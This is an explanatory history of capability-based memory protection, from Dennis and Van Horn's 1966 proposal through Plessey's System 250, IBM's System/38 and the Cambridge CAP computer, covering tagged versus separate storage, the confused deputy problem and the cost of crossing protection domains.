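# Capability-based hardware from the 1970s research machines to CHERI and Morello

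## Memory protection and the idea of a capability

In computing, a capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a piece of memory or some other object and grants the right to use it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term in 1966. Research groups in Cambridge, Berkeley and Pittsburgh later built capability systems, and a few companies sold them, but most processor designers dropped the idea in the 1980s. In 2010 the University of Cambridge and SRI International, a research institute in California, revived it in a project named CHERI. In 2022 the chip designer Arm added CHERI's capabilities to a fast modern processor, the Morello prototype.

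The gap of about forty years makes this history of some interest to people who work on AI safety. Their field also has proposals that lost their researchers or funding before anyone refuted them, and they have reason to ask what happens to such ideas later.

### What ordinary hardware protects

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, each holding one byte. A cell's number is its address. Programs are stored in the same memory as their data. The processor fetches a program's instructions one after another and carries them out. An instruction might load the contents of an address, add two numbers, store a result, or jump to another address and continue from there. A processor's instruction set is all the operations it can carry out and the bit patterns that encode them. Arm, x86 and RISC-V are current examples.

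A pointer is an address that a program keeps so that it can find something again. Conventional instruction sets use plain machine words for both integers and pointers, as Watson, Moore and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to CHERI* (2019), so the hardware has no record of what a pointer was for. If a program adds 500 to a pointer, the result is another usable pointer, to whatever lies 500 bytes further on.

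A small example shows how that turns a programming mistake into an attack. Suppose a function in the language C sets aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name at addresses 1000 to 1015. Just above it, at 1016 to 1023, is the return address, where the processor will resume once the function has finished. The programmer forgets to check the name's length before copying it into the buffer, and C doesn't check it either. If somebody types 24 bytes, the first 16 fill the buffer and the last eight overwrite the return address. When the function ends, the processor jumps to the address given by those eight bytes. A random long name would probably crash the program, but an attacker who chooses the bytes carefully can control which code runs next.

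This is a buffer overflow, and it remains common. In a *Secure by Design Alert* from February 2025, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA call such flaws "unforgivable defects", on the grounds that effective remedies have long been available and many manufacturers still don't use them. The example above is an overflow on the stack, where functions keep their temporary data. Overflows also happen on the heap, the region from which a program requests memory as it runs. Reading past the end of a buffer is also harmful, since it can expose passwords or keys stored in adjacent memory.

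Ordinary processors have two kinds of protection hardware. The first is a privileged mode, in which only the core of the operating system (the kernel) runs. Certain instructions work only in this mode. The second is the memory management unit, a circuit that translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations. It uses tables that only the kernel can change, and it divides memory into fixed-size blocks called pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, each with its own permissions to read, write or execute. Two programs can both use address 1000 and reach different memory cells, and neither can access the other's.

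None of this stops the overflow, because the buffer and the return address belong to the same program, very likely on the same page, and the program is allowed to write there. Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984) surveys the early alternatives. Its opening chapter, *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, makes the general complaint that on a conventional machine, every procedure a program calls can access everything the program can. Levy also objects that because there is only one privileged mode, any module that needs protection from the rest of the system has to go inside the kernel, which makes the kernel larger.

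### Dennis and Van Horn's definition

In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn (1966) proposed capabilities for machines that many people use at once, such as an airline booking system or MIT's own time-sharing computer. Users of such a machine want to share data and routines, and to be protected from one another's mistakes. These needs, rather than buffer overflows, prompted the proposal.

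In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the unit of protection was the segment, a variable-length block of memory addressed as one unit. Each running computation had a list of capabilities, called the C-list. Each capability pointed to one object and specified what the computation could do with it. For a segment, it allowed one of five kinds of access: execute only, read only, execute and read, read and write, or execute, read and write. Each capability also recorded whether the computation owned the object, in which case the computation could delete it or give others access.

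A program refers to memory with a pair of numbers, [*i*, *a*], where *i* is a position in its C-list and *a* is a position within the segment that the *i*-th capability designates. It therefore cannot express a reference to a segment for which it lacks a capability. Dennis and Van Horn called the set of things a program can reach a "sphere of protection"; the later and more usual term is protection domain. If a program names a capability that isn't there, tries to write through a read-only one, or runs past the end of a segment, the system suspends the program and, in the domain that created it, starts an error-handling process.

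That last case applies to the overflow. If the 16-byte name buffer had been its own segment, writing the seventeenth byte would have triggered a fault. But the hardware checks only the segment's bounds, so a buffer can still overflow into a return address in the same segment, as it can on a conventional machine. The benefit therefore depends on how finely the designers can practically divide memory into segments.

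Besides memory, a C-list could hold capabilities for input and output devices, directories, and subordinate domains. A computation could create a subordinate domain with an empty C-list and grant it some of its own capabilities, with reduced rights if necessary, but it could not grant a capability it did not hold. Dennis and Van Horn had debugging in mind. A programmer could run an untested program with access only to its own scratch data, then deal with any damage afterward.

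Dennis and Van Horn's most influential device was the protected procedure, which is code that runs in its own protection domain and that others can enter only through a capability for it. Suppose a routine S maintains a database D for two users, A and B. Neither user should be able to write to D directly, but S must be able to, even when it runs at A's request. A must also be unable to skip S's checks by jumping into the middle of its code. A therefore gets an entry capability, which only lets it start S at one of a fixed set of entry points. On entry, the system suspends A's process and starts a new one with S's C-list, to which it adds a capability for the suspended process and one other capability that A chooses to pass. This move from one protection domain to another is called a domain crossing, and it lets S update D for A without A ever holding a right to D.

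This scheme was a design on paper. Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures* describes its supervisor, the controlling program, as hypothetical. The chapter traces the C-list back to a table of segment descriptors in the Burroughs B5000, a commercial computer from 1961.

By 1984 there were enough real systems for Levy to say what they had in common. In another chapter, *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, he lists the ways in which capabilities go beyond those older descriptors. Three of them matter most here:

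- Capabilities are protected. Users can copy them, pass them as parameters and send them to other domains, but cannot forge or alter them.
- They are context-independent. Address 1000 means one thing in my program and another in yours, whereas a capability designates the same object whoever uses it.
- They carry access rights as well as an address.

The other properties on the list are that a capability doesn't depend on its object's physical location, can outlive the process that created it, and works the same way for every type of object. Levy adds that capability systems have no privileged mode. The operating system's power comes only from the capabilities it holds. Protection therefore depends on the first property, which designers have enforced either by keeping capabilities in storage that ordinary data instructions cannot alter or by marking them with a hidden tag bit.

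### Access control lists and the rings of Multics

The main rival to the capability is the access control list, a list kept with an object of who may use it and how. Both record the same facts. The computer scientist Butler Lampson supplied the standard way to see this around 1971, a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each object. (According to Neumann, in *Reminiscences on the 25th SOSP's History Day Workshop*, Lampson had proposed a mathematical function, and fellow committee members who found it too abstract talked him into the matrix.) Part of Levy's example looks like this:

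| | File1 | File2 | Mailbox10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | read, write | nothing | send |
| Sandy | read | read | send, receive |

The Mailbox10 column is that mailbox's access control list, and Fred's row lists his capabilities. With access control lists, Fred can ask for File2 by name, and the system checks the file's list and refuses. In a capability system, he cannot make the request at all because he holds no capability for File2.

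Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, compared capabilities to tickets and contrasted them with access control lists. A ticket is quick to check because anyone who presents a valid one gets access, while a list has to be searched. But an owner can revoke access by removing a name from a list, whereas copies of a ticket may be anywhere. They recommended combining the two, with a list determining who has access and a faster mechanism checking each memory reference.

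Multics did roughly that. It was a time-sharing system that MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Laboratories, and it was a contemporary of the early capability machines but not one itself. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes how the hardware worked. Multics memory consisted of segments, each with an access control list. When a user's process first asked for a segment, the supervisor looked for that user's name on the list. If it found the name, it entered a descriptor for the segment in the process's own table, with flags for reading, writing and executing, and from then on the processor checked the flags at every reference. The table resembled a C-list, but it stayed under the supervisor's control, and a program could not pass a descriptor from it to another program.

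Multics also generalised the privileged mode, replacing its two levels with eight rings numbered from 0 to 7. A process could do anything in a given ring that it could do in a higher-numbered one, so ring 0 had the most power and ring 7 the least. The supervisor occupied rings 0 and 1, and ordinary user programs ran in ring 4. Rings 2 and 3 were for user-written subsystems that needed protection from their callers, and ring 5 suited untested or borrowed code. A program could move freely to a higher-numbered ring, but it could move to a lower-numbered one only by calling an approved entry point, or gate. Instructions that could undermine this protection, such as the one that switched descriptor tables, worked only in ring 0.

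Because the rings nest, they protect inner rings from outer ones but not the reverse. If Ann's subsystem runs in ring 3 and Bob's program calls it from ring 4, Ann's data is safe from Bob's code, but Ann's code can read everything that Bob's can. Rings therefore cannot protect two parties who distrust each other. Dennis and Van Horn's protected procedure was meant for this case, since each side keeps its own C-list.

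Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledged this limitation, writing that fully general domains that were also cheap, simple and easy to program remained a difficult research problem, and that the Multics designers chose rings because they were confident they could finish them. Even so, the first Multics hardware supported rings so little that software had to implement most of the mechanism, and the system originally used only three rings.

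### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities over access control lists comes from an accident with a billing file. Hardy (1988) tells it in *The Confused Deputy* as a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also gathered statistics on which language features people used, and it wrote them to a file in SYSX named STAT. To make that possible, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in its home directory. The company's billing records, in a file named BILL, were in the same directory. Then:

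1. A user who had learned the name of the billing file ran the compiler and gave (SYSX)BILL as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. It had.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and they were gone.

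The user had no right to access BILL, but no check failed. The compiler was a deputy with authority from both the user and its licence, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file.

The obvious fixes don't work. If the compiler refused to write output files in other directories, it would block people who have good reasons to put them there. Refusing anything in SYSX would block users with legitimate access to that directory, which didn't yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only BILL would mean revising the compiler every time another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to apply, but some programs soon needed more than two, and files were not the only things that needed protection. When Hardy last wrote out the rule for when a program may open a file, it contained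 fourteen "ands" and "ors".

A finer-grained access control list doesn't help either. If the list on BILL includes the compiler but no ordinary user, the operating system still checks whether the compiler may write to BILL, and still allows the write.

In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, which it received at installation, and uses it to write its statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the destination file instead of a file name, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output. The user cannot direct the output to BILL without a capability that permits writing to BILL, which the user does not have. Anyone can type a file name, so permission to use the file must be decided separately, whereas a user who passes a capability supplies both the choice of file and the permission to use it.

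Capabilities solve this problem only if the compiler stops accepting file names and looking them up with its own capabilities. Hardy warns that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. He also reports that systems built on capabilities from the start were usually smaller than their rivals and performed very well, but he gives no measurements, and he was a senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind one such system, KeyKOS. His argument about the billing file doesn't depend on those claims.

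The same reasoning applies to single pointers, with the kernel as the deputy. A program often asks the kernel to place data in one of the program's buffers. The kernel can write almost anywhere, so a mistaken length can misdirect its write past the buffer's end. Watson and colleagues point out that this overflow can't happen if the program passes a capability for the buffer and the kernel writes only through that capability.

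### The machines

The dates up to 1981 come from Levy and mark when developers designed or introduced each system. Four of the entries (the PDP-1 system, CAL-TSS, Hydra and StarOS) are operating systems rather than processors. The last line draws on a chart by Moore (2025) in *About CHERI*.

| System | Year | Place | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-1 time-sharing system | 1967 | MIT | Served students until the mid-1970s |
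| Magic Number Machine | 1967 | University of Chicago | Funding ran out before completion |
| CAL-TSS | 1968 | University of California, Berkeley | Abandoned in 1971, short of its performance goals |
| System 250 | 1969 | Plessey, UK | First capability system to reach industry |
| CAP | 1970 | University of Cambridge | Ran as a research machine, never a product |
| Hydra | 1971 | Carnegie Mellon, Pittsburgh | Ran as a research system, never a product |
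| StarOS | 1975 | Carnegie Mellon, Pittsburgh | Ran as a research system, never a product |
| System/38 | 1978 | IBM, Rochester, Minnesota | Sold commercially; the AS/400 succeeded it in 1988 |
| iAPX 432 | 1981 | Intel, Oregon | Failed in the market |
| CHERI | 2010 | University of Cambridge and SRI International | Still in development |
| Morello | 2022 | Arm, UK | Research prototype |
| CHERIoT; Codasip's CHERI-RISC-V | by 2025 | Microsoft and SCI Semiconductor; Codasip | Moving from research towards products |

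## Two ways to make a capability unforgeable

A capability in memory is a string of bits, so the hardware needs a way to distinguish a real one from a number with the same bits. *Capability-Based Addressing* (Fabry, 1974) compared two methods, separate storage and tag bits.

### The rules of each scheme

A processor works on values in registers, a handful of storage slots inside the processor, and copies values between them and memory. In a design with separate storage, the processor has one set of registers for data and another for capabilities, and the system sets each segment to hold one or the other when it creates it. Instructions can copy data only between data segments and data registers, and capabilities only between capability segments and capability registers. Arithmetic works only on data. A program can therefore copy a capability it holds, but it has no instructions for assembling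 a new one.

Tagging removes the division between segments and adds at least one bit to every word, the fixed-size unit in which a machine handles memory. Fabry's rules were roughly these:

- When the processor copies a word, it copies the tag too.
- Arithmetic and logical instructions accept only words with a data tag, and their results always get a data tag.
- When a program uses a word to address a segment, the processor first checks that the tag marks a capability.

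*The Cambridge CAP Computer and Its Operating System* (Wilkes and Needham, 1979) outlines a slightly looser version. A program may load a capability into an arithmetic register and look at its bits, but anything it stores from that register gets a tag of 0.

Suppose a program has learned the bits of a capability for Tymshare's billing records and writes them into its own memory. With separate storage, the bits go into a data segment. The program has only data rights to that segment, so trying to load the bits into a capability register causes a fault. With tags, the load fails because the tag is 0.

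Some part of the system still has to create genuine capabilities. With separate storage, a trusted procedure holds two capabilities for the same segment, one for accessing its contents as capabilities and the other for accessing them as data. Wilkes and Needham compare this procedure to the Royal Mint, which may legally do what would be forgery anywhere else. On a tagged machine, the trusted procedure can use an instruction that changes a tag from 0 to 1.

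Fabry considered the two schemes equivalent in principle, since a structure built under one has a counterpart under the other. The choice between them depended on cost and convenience.

### Separate storage at Chicago and Plessey

In 1967, a group at the University of Chicago began the Magic Number Machine, the first attempt to build capability hardware and software together. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, it had sixteen registers for data and six for capabilities. To reach a word in memory, a program loaded a capability for the segment into a capability register, then named that register and an offset. The processor added the offset to the segment's starting address, stored in the capability. It also checked that the result lay inside the segment and that the capability allowed that kind of access.

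Each capability contained its segment's starting address, which made access simple but moving segments laborious. Memory was scarce, so the operating system often had to move segments within memory or out to secondary storage. When a segment's address changed, the system had to find and correct every capability for it. Storing capabilities separately from data confined the search to capability segments, but Fabry, who had worked on the machine, judged the overhead still substantial.

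Its protected procedures were also weaker than Dennis and Van Horn's. A procedure ran with its caller's capabilities as well as its own, so the caller had no protection from it, although it was protected from the caller. Fabry reported that the machine's instruction for entering a procedure could be as efficient as an ordinary call. He described the machine's stack handling as "quite weak", and two-way protection would have depended on it.

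The design reached industry through Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge, who had learned about capabilities on visits to Chicago and described them in a book on time-sharing. He sent a draft to Jack Cotton at Plessey, a British company that was developing a computer to control telephone exchanges. Cotton added capabilities to the computer, and Fabry later advised the company. The resulting System 250 was the first working machine with capability hardware, as Levy recounts in *The Plessey System 250*, another chapter of his 1984 book.

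Plessey wanted capabilities more for reliability than for secrecy. Its target was a mean time between failures of 50 years. Engineers would have to repair and upgrade the machine while it handled calls, so the design let up to eight processors share up to eight storage modules, and any processor could take over from another. A faulty processor might corrupt the others' work in the shared memory, but capabilities limited the damage to the segments it held capabilities for.

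The System 250 also fixed the problem of moving segments. It loaded a capability like this:

1. The program names a slot in a capability segment that it can already reach. The slot contains 24 bits, of which eight give access rights and sixteen are an index.
2. The processor uses the index to find an entry in the System Capability Table, which all the processors share. The entry gives the segment's starting address and size, along with a checksum.
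3. The processor combines the address and size with the rights and puts the result into one of eight 48-bit capability registers.
4. Each later access names that register and an offset. The processor checks the offset against the size and the operation against the rights.

If a segment moved, the operating system had to correct one table entry and any registers in use, but not the capabilities in memory. Those capabilities also shrank to three bytes each.

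The 16-bit index limited main memory to 65,536 segments at once. Each table entry took three 24-bit words, or nine bytes, and the table had to stay in memory permanently. A full table would have occupied 589,824 bytes, or three of the eight storage modules at their maximum capacity. To refer to segments on disk, Plessey used a second format containing a disk address, and the operating system converted every capability in a capability segment whenever that segment moved between disk and memory.

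Separate storage is awkward for programmers too. A telephone exchange might keep a record for each subscriber, with a telephone number and a pointer to the record for the subscriber's line. The number is data and the pointer is a capability, so they cannot share a segment. The programmer can split the record across two segments, but then has more segments to manage and may need an extra disk access. Alternatively, the record can contain the capability's position in a C-list, say 12. But 12 identifies the capability only in that C-list, so any other program that shares the record needs the same capability in slot 12 of its own C-list.

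Compilers can hide much of this. Two later systems, StarOS and Intel's iAPX 432, reduced it by dividing each segment into a data part and a capability part. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* notes that this halves the number of segments for the many objects that need both.

### Tags on IBM's System/38

IBM announced the System/38 in 1978 and delivered it in 1980. Customers saw it as an ordinary business computer, which they could at first program only in the commercial languages COBOL and RPG III, but underneath it was a tagged capability machine. According to Levy's chapter *The IBM System/38*, each 32-bit word took up 40 bits of physical memory: 32 for the contents, seven for an error-correcting code and one for the tag.

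A System/38 capability, which IBM called a pointer, was 16 bytes long and so covered four words. When a program stored one with a valid pointer instruction, the hardware set the tag on each word. Any instruction that needed a pointer checked all four tags. Programs could read a pointer's bits, but if an ordinary instruction changed part of one, the machine cleared the tag on the affected word and the pointer stopped working. In the buffer-overflow example, if the return address had been a tagged capability, the long name would still have overwritten it, but the processor would have faulted instead of jumping to the attacker's address.

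Four consecutive words can all have their tags set without forming a single pointer. Suppose a program stores one pointer at addresses 1008 to 1023 and another at 1024 to 1039. The four words at addresses 1016 to 1031 all have their tags set, but they contain the second half of one pointer and the first half of the next. System/38 therefore required every pointer to start at a multiple of 16, which rules out 1016. Levy mentions that a second tag bit could instead mark the first word of each pointer, but this would have doubled the number of tag bits.

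The tags also had to survive on disk, where a page held 512 bytes and could contain at most 32 pointers. IBM used 520-byte disk blocks, and the extra eight bytes recorded the page's address, whether the page contained any pointers, and where the first one was. The tags went into unused bytes inside that first pointer, and the hardware restored them when it read the page back.

### What survived in IBM i

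IBM followed the System/38 with the AS/400 in 1988 and later moved that line to PowerPC processors. The AS/400's operating system, now named IBM i, runs on IBM's Power servers. Customers have been able to buy machines with tagged pointers since 1980. This line is therefore the main commercial counterexample to the claim that capability hardware went unused until CHERI, though how good a counterexample it is depends on which parts of the System/38's protection remain.

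IBM's PowerPC AS processors inherited their memory tags from the System/38. IBM has never documented the instructions that handle the tags, but *The PowerPC AS Tagged Memory Extensions*, by the programmer Hugo Landau, reconstructs them from public fragments. One instruction loads 16 bytes and copies their tag into a status register. Another interrupts the program if that tag is 0. An ordinary write to any part of a pointer still clears its tag. The processor also raises an exception if an offset would take a program from one 16-megabyte region of memory into another. This check is off for addresses below 256 terabytes. Silent Signal's *Control Flow Integrity on IBM i* (2024) describes another feature inherited from the System/38, a single address space that covers both memory and disk for the whole system.

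Since loading a pointer and checking its tag are separate steps, a program written in machine code could leave out the check. IBM i prevents this by not accepting programs in machine code. Programs arrive in an intermediate language, and a translator inside the operating system turns them into machine code with the checks in place. The System/38 also translated programs this way, and the approach later let IBM change processors without breaking its customers' software. But with this approach, the tags provide no security against anyone who can run their own machine code, as Landau stresses. Alexei Pytel of IBM called the mechanism "hardware-assisted software" in a 2001 mailing-list discussion. CHERI's processors, by contrast, apply their checks to any machine code. IBM's tags also work on POWER9 computers that IBM does not sell, but no operating system except IBM i uses them, according to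 Talospace's *POWER9 and tagged memory and why you care* (2022).

The System/38 had two kinds of pointer. An authorised pointer contained access rights, making it a full capability. An unauthorised pointer only identified the object, and the machine looked up the rights in the user's profile, a list of what that user could access. In *Capability Based Addressing*, a post to a mailing list for users of these machines, Carr (1998) relayed an explanation from Frank Soltis, one of their architects. To obtain C2 certification, a US government security rating, IBM "had to take the capabilities out of the pointers for all user code". Only the operating system's own code still used them. The obstacle was probably revocation, because an authorised pointer kept its rights for as long as the object existed, even if the owner later wanted to withdraw them.

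Soltis concluded that the AS/400 was not a capability-based machine. Landau calls it one, but Soltis's description fits the usual definition better. A user program on IBM i cannot forge references, but holding a reference does not by itself give the program the right to use it.

Whether a pointer contains rights matters for the confused deputy problem. The System/38 allowed a program to run with its owner's profile as well as its caller's, which gave it two sources of authority, as Tymshare's compiler had. If a user gives such a program a pointer to the billing file, and the pointer contains no rights, the machine may approve the write because the owner's profile permits it. IBM's line therefore shows that tagged memory could survive commercially for decades, but it is much weaker evidence about capabilities as a way to pass authority.

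### Fabry's forecast and the objections from Cambridge

In 1974, Fabry expected tags to "dominate in the long run". Separate storage had advantages, since it needed no extra bits, let capabilities and data words have different lengths, and kept capabilities where the operating system could find them. But he thought all of these advantages depended on the technology of the day, whereas some of the disadvantages, such as needing two segments for most objects, were intrinsic.

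Wilkes and Needham disagreed five years later, after building CAP, a Cambridge machine that stored capabilities separately from data. They accepted that tags would reduce the number of small segments, but they had three objections to tags.

CAP's capability segments allowed exceptions that a simple tag scheme did not. The operating system sometimes needed to relax the rules for a single procedure, for example by letting the code that tidied up after an interrupt treat one particular capability segment as data. Wilkes and Needham suspected that somebody could devise an equivalent for tags.

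They put more weight on searching. CAP's operating system had to find capabilities when it saved them in the filing system, and also when it was about to destroy a segment or remove it from main memory. If capabilities could be anywhere, each of these jobs seemed to require a scan through all of memory. Wilkes and Needham allowed that this might not be "an insuperable objection", and the System/38 had in fact avoided all three scans:

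- It had no separate filing system. The hardware saved and restored the tags along with each page.
- It never reused a segment's identifier, so a leftover pointer to a deleted object merely caused an exception.
- A pointer had the same form whether its object was in memory or on disk, and the hardware looked up the current location in a table.

Fabry had recommended much the same design in his paper, with a permanent code for each segment, a hash table to locate it, and a small fast memory for recent lookups. The design required a longer pointer. IBM's was 16 bytes, more than five times the size of Plessey's.

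Wilkes and Needham's remaining objection was the cost of memory. They expected memory to become the most expensive part of a computer, so longer words would raise the price of the whole machine almost in proportion. One tag bit for every *n* bits increases the amount of memory by 1/*n*. For the two machines with separate storage, the table shows how much memory a tag on every word would have added.

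| Machine | Bits of memory per tag | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Number Machine, if tagged | 16 | 6.3% |
| System 250, if tagged | 24 | 4.2% |
| System/38 and early AS/400 | 32 | 3.1% |
| First PowerPC AS/400s (probably) | 64 | 1.6% |
| IBM i on current Power servers | 128 | 0.8% |
| CHERI, with 128-bit capabilities | 128 | 0.8% |

Even in 1979, then, the tags people objected to took up about 3% of the memory on a machine with 32-bit words. The System/38 already used seven times as much for error correction. One tag per 16-byte pointer is enough if every pointer starts at an address that is a multiple of 16, so the System/38 didn't strictly need four. IBM could reduce the number later without changing any software, because the PowerPC instructions test only whether all the tags on a 16-byte unit are set.

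On its current servers, IBM seems to have eliminated the extra memory for tags. The early AS/400 needed specially widened memory modules, but Power servers use standard ones. In *The Talos II, Blackbird POWER9 systems support tagged memory*, Landau infers that the tags are stored in the bits that standard server memory sets aside for error correction. Landau asked owners of POWER9 machines how much memory their operating systems could see. On one with 64 gigabytes, only 317 megabytes were missing for all purposes, and the tags would have needed about 509. Landau also ruled out the processor's cache and the firmware. The error-correction bits appear to have room. According to an IBM paper on an earlier memory system, a pair of modules supplies 144 bits at a time, and data and checks use 140 of them. That leaves four spare bits for every 128 bits of data, and a tag needs one. IBM has not published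 its method, so this remains an inference.

When Levy reviewed the question in 1984, separate storage was still ahead of tagging. Levy thought memory cost should no longer matter, and credited separate storage's lead to high-level languages, whose compilers hid the awkwardness of C-lists from programmers. The machines with separate storage have since disappeared, while IBM's line and CHERI both use tags, as Fabry predicted, although two surviving designs are a small sample. Searching can still be a problem, because to cancel a capability after handing it out, a system may have to find every copy, and on a tagged machine the copies could be anywhere in memory.

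## The Cambridge CAP computer

Wilkes and Needham based their objections to tags on nine years of work on CAP. In *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, another chapter of the 1984 book, Levy calls CAP the first successful capability system that a university built in both hardware and software. Work began in 1970, after Wilkes's visits to Chicago. Needham led the project, David Wheeler designed the hardware, and Robin Walker worked out the protection scheme in a doctoral thesis. CAP entered service in 1976, and people outside the research group also used it.

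The group wanted to show that a computer with no privileged mode could run a tightly protected general-purpose operating system. At any moment, the running code should be able to reach only the data it needed. Wilkes and Needham cared less about secrecy than about what they called ruggedness. If a bug or a hardware fault sends a program to the wrong part of memory, a tightly protected machine will probably stop it before the damage spreads, and the failed check shows where to look for the cause.

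Like many conventional machines, CAP had registers for the start, length and access rights of the segments in use. Conventional machines let only privileged code load such registers, whereas CAP let any program load them, but only with genuine capabilities. Wilkes and Needham compare these approaches to two ways of stopping people from firing a gun. One is to let only trusted people load it and the other is to put a guard on the ammunition, and either is enough by itself.

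### Following one memory reference

CAP was a 32-bit machine with 192K words (768 kilobytes) of memory. A microprogram with its own small memory carried out each instruction as a series of simpler steps.

Programs on Plessey's System 250 loaded capability registers explicitly, whereas a CAP program gave an address in three parts, such as 4/3/26, and the machine loaded the capability automatically. The 4 selects a capability segment, CAP's form of the C-list. The 3 selects a slot in that segment, and the 26 selects a word in the segment that the slot's capability designates. A running procedure could use up to 16 capability segments of 256 slots each, for a total of 4,096 capabilities.

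CAP's processes formed a tree, so those capabilities did not contain memory addresses. The Master Coordinator was at the top and shared out the processor's time. User processes came below it, and each could create subprocesses. Every process had a process resource list, which covered everything its procedures might use. Each entry referred to a capability belonging to the parent process. Only the Master Coordinator's list, the master resource list, gave physical addresses.

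Suppose a user's program asks to read 4/3/26. The microprogram works back up the tree:

1. It reads slot 3 of capability segment 4. The capability there refers to entry 12 of the process resource list and allows reading only, in a block of 50 words that starts at word 100.
2. It reads entry 12. This refers to one of the Master Coordinator's capabilities and allows reading and writing in the whole of a 500-word segment.
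3. It reads the Master Coordinator's capability, which places those 500 words 2,000 words into a larger region.
4. It reads the master resource list, which says that the region starts at physical address 40,000.

The word is therefore at 40,000 + 2,000 + 100 + 26, or 42,126. The offset of 26 is within the 50-word limit, and all four entries allow reading, so the access can go ahead. Fetching this one word takes four extra memory reads.

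In return, a parent could control its subprocesses without help from the operating system. It could write a child's resource list as ordinary data, because every entry had to lead back to one of the parent's own capabilities, and each step could only reduce the rights.

CAP avoided most of the extra reads by caching the results. Its capability unit had 64 registers, each of which could hold one fully worked-out capability: a physical address, a size and a set of rights. The unit searched them four at a time. If it found the right one, it checked the access and accessed the word directly. Otherwise, the microprogram followed the chain, stored the result in the unit and retried the instruction. If a capability it needed along the way was also missing, it abandoned the first lookup, loaded the missing capability and started again.

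When a program moved to another protection domain, the unit also kept the old domain's entries in its registers. The new domain could not use them, but they became usable again when the program returned.

Wilkes and Needham had expected 64 registers to be more than enough, but found them only adequate. Some held capability segments and resource lists for the unit's own bookkeeping. Others held duplicates, because nearly every procedure used the same support code for the programming language Algol 68C but each referred to it by a different slot number.

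### Protected procedures and the ENTER instruction

Every program on CAP, including the operating system, consisted of protected procedures. A process normally used six capability segments, and the ENTER instruction, which called a protected procedure, changed five of them:

| Segment | Capabilities in it | Effect of ENTER |
|---|---|---|
| G (global) | Things every procedure in the process may use | Stays the same |
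| A (argument) | Arguments from the caller | Becomes the caller's N |
| N (new argument) | Arguments for the next procedure | Starts undefined |
| P (program) | The procedure's code | Changes to the new procedure's |
| I (interface) | Workspace for this procedure in this process | Changes to the new procedure's |
| R (resource) | The particular object the procedure manages | Changes to the new procedure's |

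The caller needed an enter capability, which identified the new P, I and R segments but gave no access to them. ENTER saved the caller's segments and its place in the code on a stack, switched to the new segments and jumped to the first word of the procedure. A RETURN instruction reversed these steps. As in Dennis and Van Horn's design, the caller could not start the procedure halfway through, and the caller and the procedure kept separate capabilities, apart from those in the G segment. Their design started a new process for each call, whereas CAP changed capability segments within the same process.

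On the CAP, a protected procedure could guard an object such as a file directory. Needham and Walker explain in *The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system* (1977) that every directory had an identical P segment, which held capabilities for the code of a directory manager named DIRMAN. Each directory also had its own R segment, which held a capability for its table of file names and disk locations. A user held an enter capability for DIRMAN with one particular R segment attached. This let the user ask DIRMAN to store or look up a file, but not access the table directly.

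An enter capability also had a few access bits, which ENTER placed in a register for the procedure to inspect. The owner of a directory could copy its capability with some bits switched off and give an untrusted program the copy, which allowed only lookups.

DIRMAN used five bits, the first of which allowed the holder to create entries. The other four had no fixed meaning, because each entry in a directory had its own matrix of zeros and ones. DIRMAN treated the four bits as a row vector and multiplied it by the matrix, using AND for multiplication and OR for addition, to find out what the holder could do with that entry. The system library had two kinds of entry, one for utilities such as the text editor and one for parts of the operating system such as MAKEPACK, which built new protected procedures.

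| Holder | Four bits | Text editor | MAKEPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program librarian | 1000 | Change the matrix | Change the matrix |
| Utility programmers | 0100 | Run, inspect, modify, replace | Nothing |
| System programmers | 0010 | Nothing | Run, inspect, modify, replace |
| Command program, for ordinary users | 0001 | Run | Run |

The librarian had to change an entry's matrix to allow deletion before deleting the entry, which made accidental deletion less likely. DIRMAN checked the bits in the capability to determine whether an operation was allowed, so it did not need to identify the caller.

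Making a new protected procedure for every object took time and space, so the operating system often used software capabilities instead. A software capability was a bit pattern in a capability segment, where users could not forge it. The hardware did not interpret the pattern, but a protected procedure read it to decide whether to carry out a request. To send a message, for example, a process presented a software capability for the sending end of a channel.

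### The cost of crossing domains

Small protection domains are practical only if programs can move between them quickly. *In Support of Domain Structure for Operating Systems* (Cook, 1979) reports that a protected procedure call on CAP, which switched to another domain and back, took 0.24 milliseconds. This was twenty times as long as a simple procedure call, which took 12 microseconds. Cook thought these overheads "uncomfortably high", but pointed out that protected procedures spent much less time checking their arguments than conventional system calls did.

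The total overhead also depends on how often programs switch domains. Cook's baseline was a conventional machine with a user mode and a supervisor mode, where each request to the operating system crosses one barrier. On CAP, the first ENTER of a request corresponds to that crossing, and any further ones are overhead from dividing the operating system into small domains. Cook added counters to the microprogram and ran two heavily used programs, the Algol 68C compiler and Genesis, which generated the operating system.

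| | Algol 68C compiler | Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the operating system | 11,786 | 1,733 |
| Further ENTERs | 2,810 | 6,135 |
| Further ENTERs per request | 0.24 | 3.54 |

The further ENTERs, at 0.24 milliseconds each, take about 0.7 seconds in total for the compiler and 1.5 seconds for Genesis. Cook concluded that designers need not worry too much about the time spent switching between domains when choosing their size, even though a typical protected procedure on CAP had only about 200 lines of code.

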